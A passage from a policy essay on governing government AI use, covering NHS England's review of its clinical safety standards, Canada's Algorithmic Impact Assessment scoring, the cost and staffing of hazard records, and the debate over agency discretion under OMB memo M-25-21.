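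A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The questionnaire covered lighter rules for low-risk products, standard templates, help for small organisations, and old systems that never followed the standards. Its question on AI was in the part about implementation guidance, but NHS England expects changes to the standards to come mainly from another part. New material on AI may therefore be only advisory, even if the revised standards become binding. NHS England plans to publish its response with a proposed approach to the revision.

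### Canada's single questionnaire

Canadian federal departments that automate decisions about people must all complete the same online questionnaire, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains. The current version, on a page dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77.

The answers to the risk questions produce a raw impact score. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from that score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. Systems at higher levels face stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement.

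Suppose a program that screens benefit claims has a raw score of 93. That is 55% of the maximum, which puts the program in Level III, or high impact. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, it can deduct 15%:

93 × 0.85 ≈ 79, and 79 ÷ 169 ≈ 47%

The program moves down to Level II, or moderate impact. The department has missed 15 mitigation points, and the calculation is the same whether they were for minor paperwork or for the most important safeguard. Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) groups most of the mitigation questions under data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, not under the risks they address. Points for good record-keeping can therefore help offset the risk points for a danger that record-keeping does not reduce.

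Departments that do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it means that missing information makes the system look safer.

The questionnaire covers how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, which many risk forms neglect. Departments have to complete it again before launch and publish the final results, so outsiders can compare systems across the government. It is a reasonable way to decide how much scrutiny a system needs, but a department would still need a separate trace to find out whether its safeguards match its hazards.

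### Cost and scarce staff

The cost of a trace is easy to underestimate. FDA first estimated that an infusion pump's assurance case would take 56 hours, one hour for each hazard in its draft guidance. According to the Federal Register notice, it doubled the estimate after a commenter objected that manufacturers would have to revisit each hazard at several stages of development. FDA also based its hourly cost of $65 on the wages of marketing managers and lawyers, although engineers and clinicians would do much of the work.

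The pump figures allow a rough estimate of the work needed for the US government's 445 high-impact uses of AI. If each use had 20 hazards, agencies would need 8,900 records. At FDA's figure of two hours per record, that would take 17,800 hours, or about ten people working for a year. One commenter's estimate for an experienced pump team was ten hours per record, which would bring the total to 89,000 hours, or about 50 people working for a year. The federal government as a whole could staff either.

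The estimate leaves out finding the hazards and testing the mitigations, which could easily cost more than keeping the records because many agencies would be starting from nothing. However, an agency that has not done this work does not know what risk it is accepting. Much of the expense therefore comes from managing the risk properly, not from documenting it.

Skilled staff may be harder to find than money. Langevin reports that 317,000 federal workers left the government in 2025, and that cuts eliminated entire digital teams, including DHS's AI Corps. Britain's experience suggests what happens when a rule requires skills that organisations lack.

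Agencies could reduce the work by starting with hazards that could kill people or make them lose their home or income. They could also share the work. M-25-21 directs them to reuse assessments of AI performance and, where possible, to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. If one agency analysed a note-writing tool, others could start with that agency's list of hazards and the supplier's test results, then add what differs in their own offices. An agency that cannot do this much should get help before it uses AI for high-impact decisions.

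### Empty records and convenient labels

Staff can fill in all nine items without thinking about any of them, so somebody has to compare the record with the real system. No form would have prevented the false claim about fire suppression in the Nimrod's safety case.

An inspector can check a random sample of entries instead of all of them. Suppose an agency lists 40 hazards and four entries cite safeguards that do not exist. An inspector who checks five entries at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one of the four, and one who checks ten has a 70% chance. Staff who know that an inspector may ask to see a safeguard also have a reason to write the entry carefully.

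A more demanding record gives agencies a stronger incentive to avoid the high-impact label. Under M-25-21, an official who decides that a use in a presumed high-impact category does not qualify must document the decision for the chief AI officer, who can reverse it at any time. OMB could require the official to also name the most serious hazard and explain what would stop a wrong output from causing harm. The agency would then have to do a small part of the analysis to avoid the label.

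Britain's standards leave less room for relabelling because they apply to health IT systems in general, whether or not the software is the main basis for a decision. If the review introduces risk tiers, hospitals and suppliers will have a new reason to argue that their systems belong in a lower tier.

### The case for agency discretion

Agencies do very different work, and the people closest to it usually understand its dangers best. A hospital can count allergic reactions, but a police agency that uses AI to identify suspects may never learn how many innocent people it investigated. Requiring that agency to report residual risk as a number would encourage it to invent one. Officials might also put more effort into satisfying OMB than into protecting the public. And since nobody has shown which method of managing AI risk works best, the government could learn more by letting agencies try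 several than by imposing one.

Delay can also do harm. The Veterans Affairs program REACH VET uses predictive models to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. If a better model were ready, waiting three months to complete its hazard log could lead to preventable deaths. OMB recognises this problem in general terms by requiring agencies to consider the impacts of not using AI as well as those of using it.

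Langevin, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, accepts that agencies need flexibility, because a clinical tool can cause different harms from one used in benefits or law enforcement. But Langevin separates differences in risks from differences in the procedures for managing them. A hospital and a benefits office need different lists of hazards, but that is no reason for only one of them to record who is responsible for each mitigation. When every agency designs its own procedures, the quality of protection depends more on the agency's staff and budget than on the danger to the public.

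This distinction answers much of the case for discretion, if OMB prescribes only what the record must contain. The police agency could describe its residual risk in words and admit what it does not know. Agencies could still choose their own methods, severity scales and limits on acceptable risk, and a common record would make the results of those choices easier to compare.

It does not address the argument about delay, but the waivers in M-25-21 could. If waiting would put more veterans at risk, Veterans Affairs could use a waiver to launch the better suicide-risk model with an incomplete trace, as long as the department's chief AI officer recorded the hazards not yet analysed and set a date for finishing the work.
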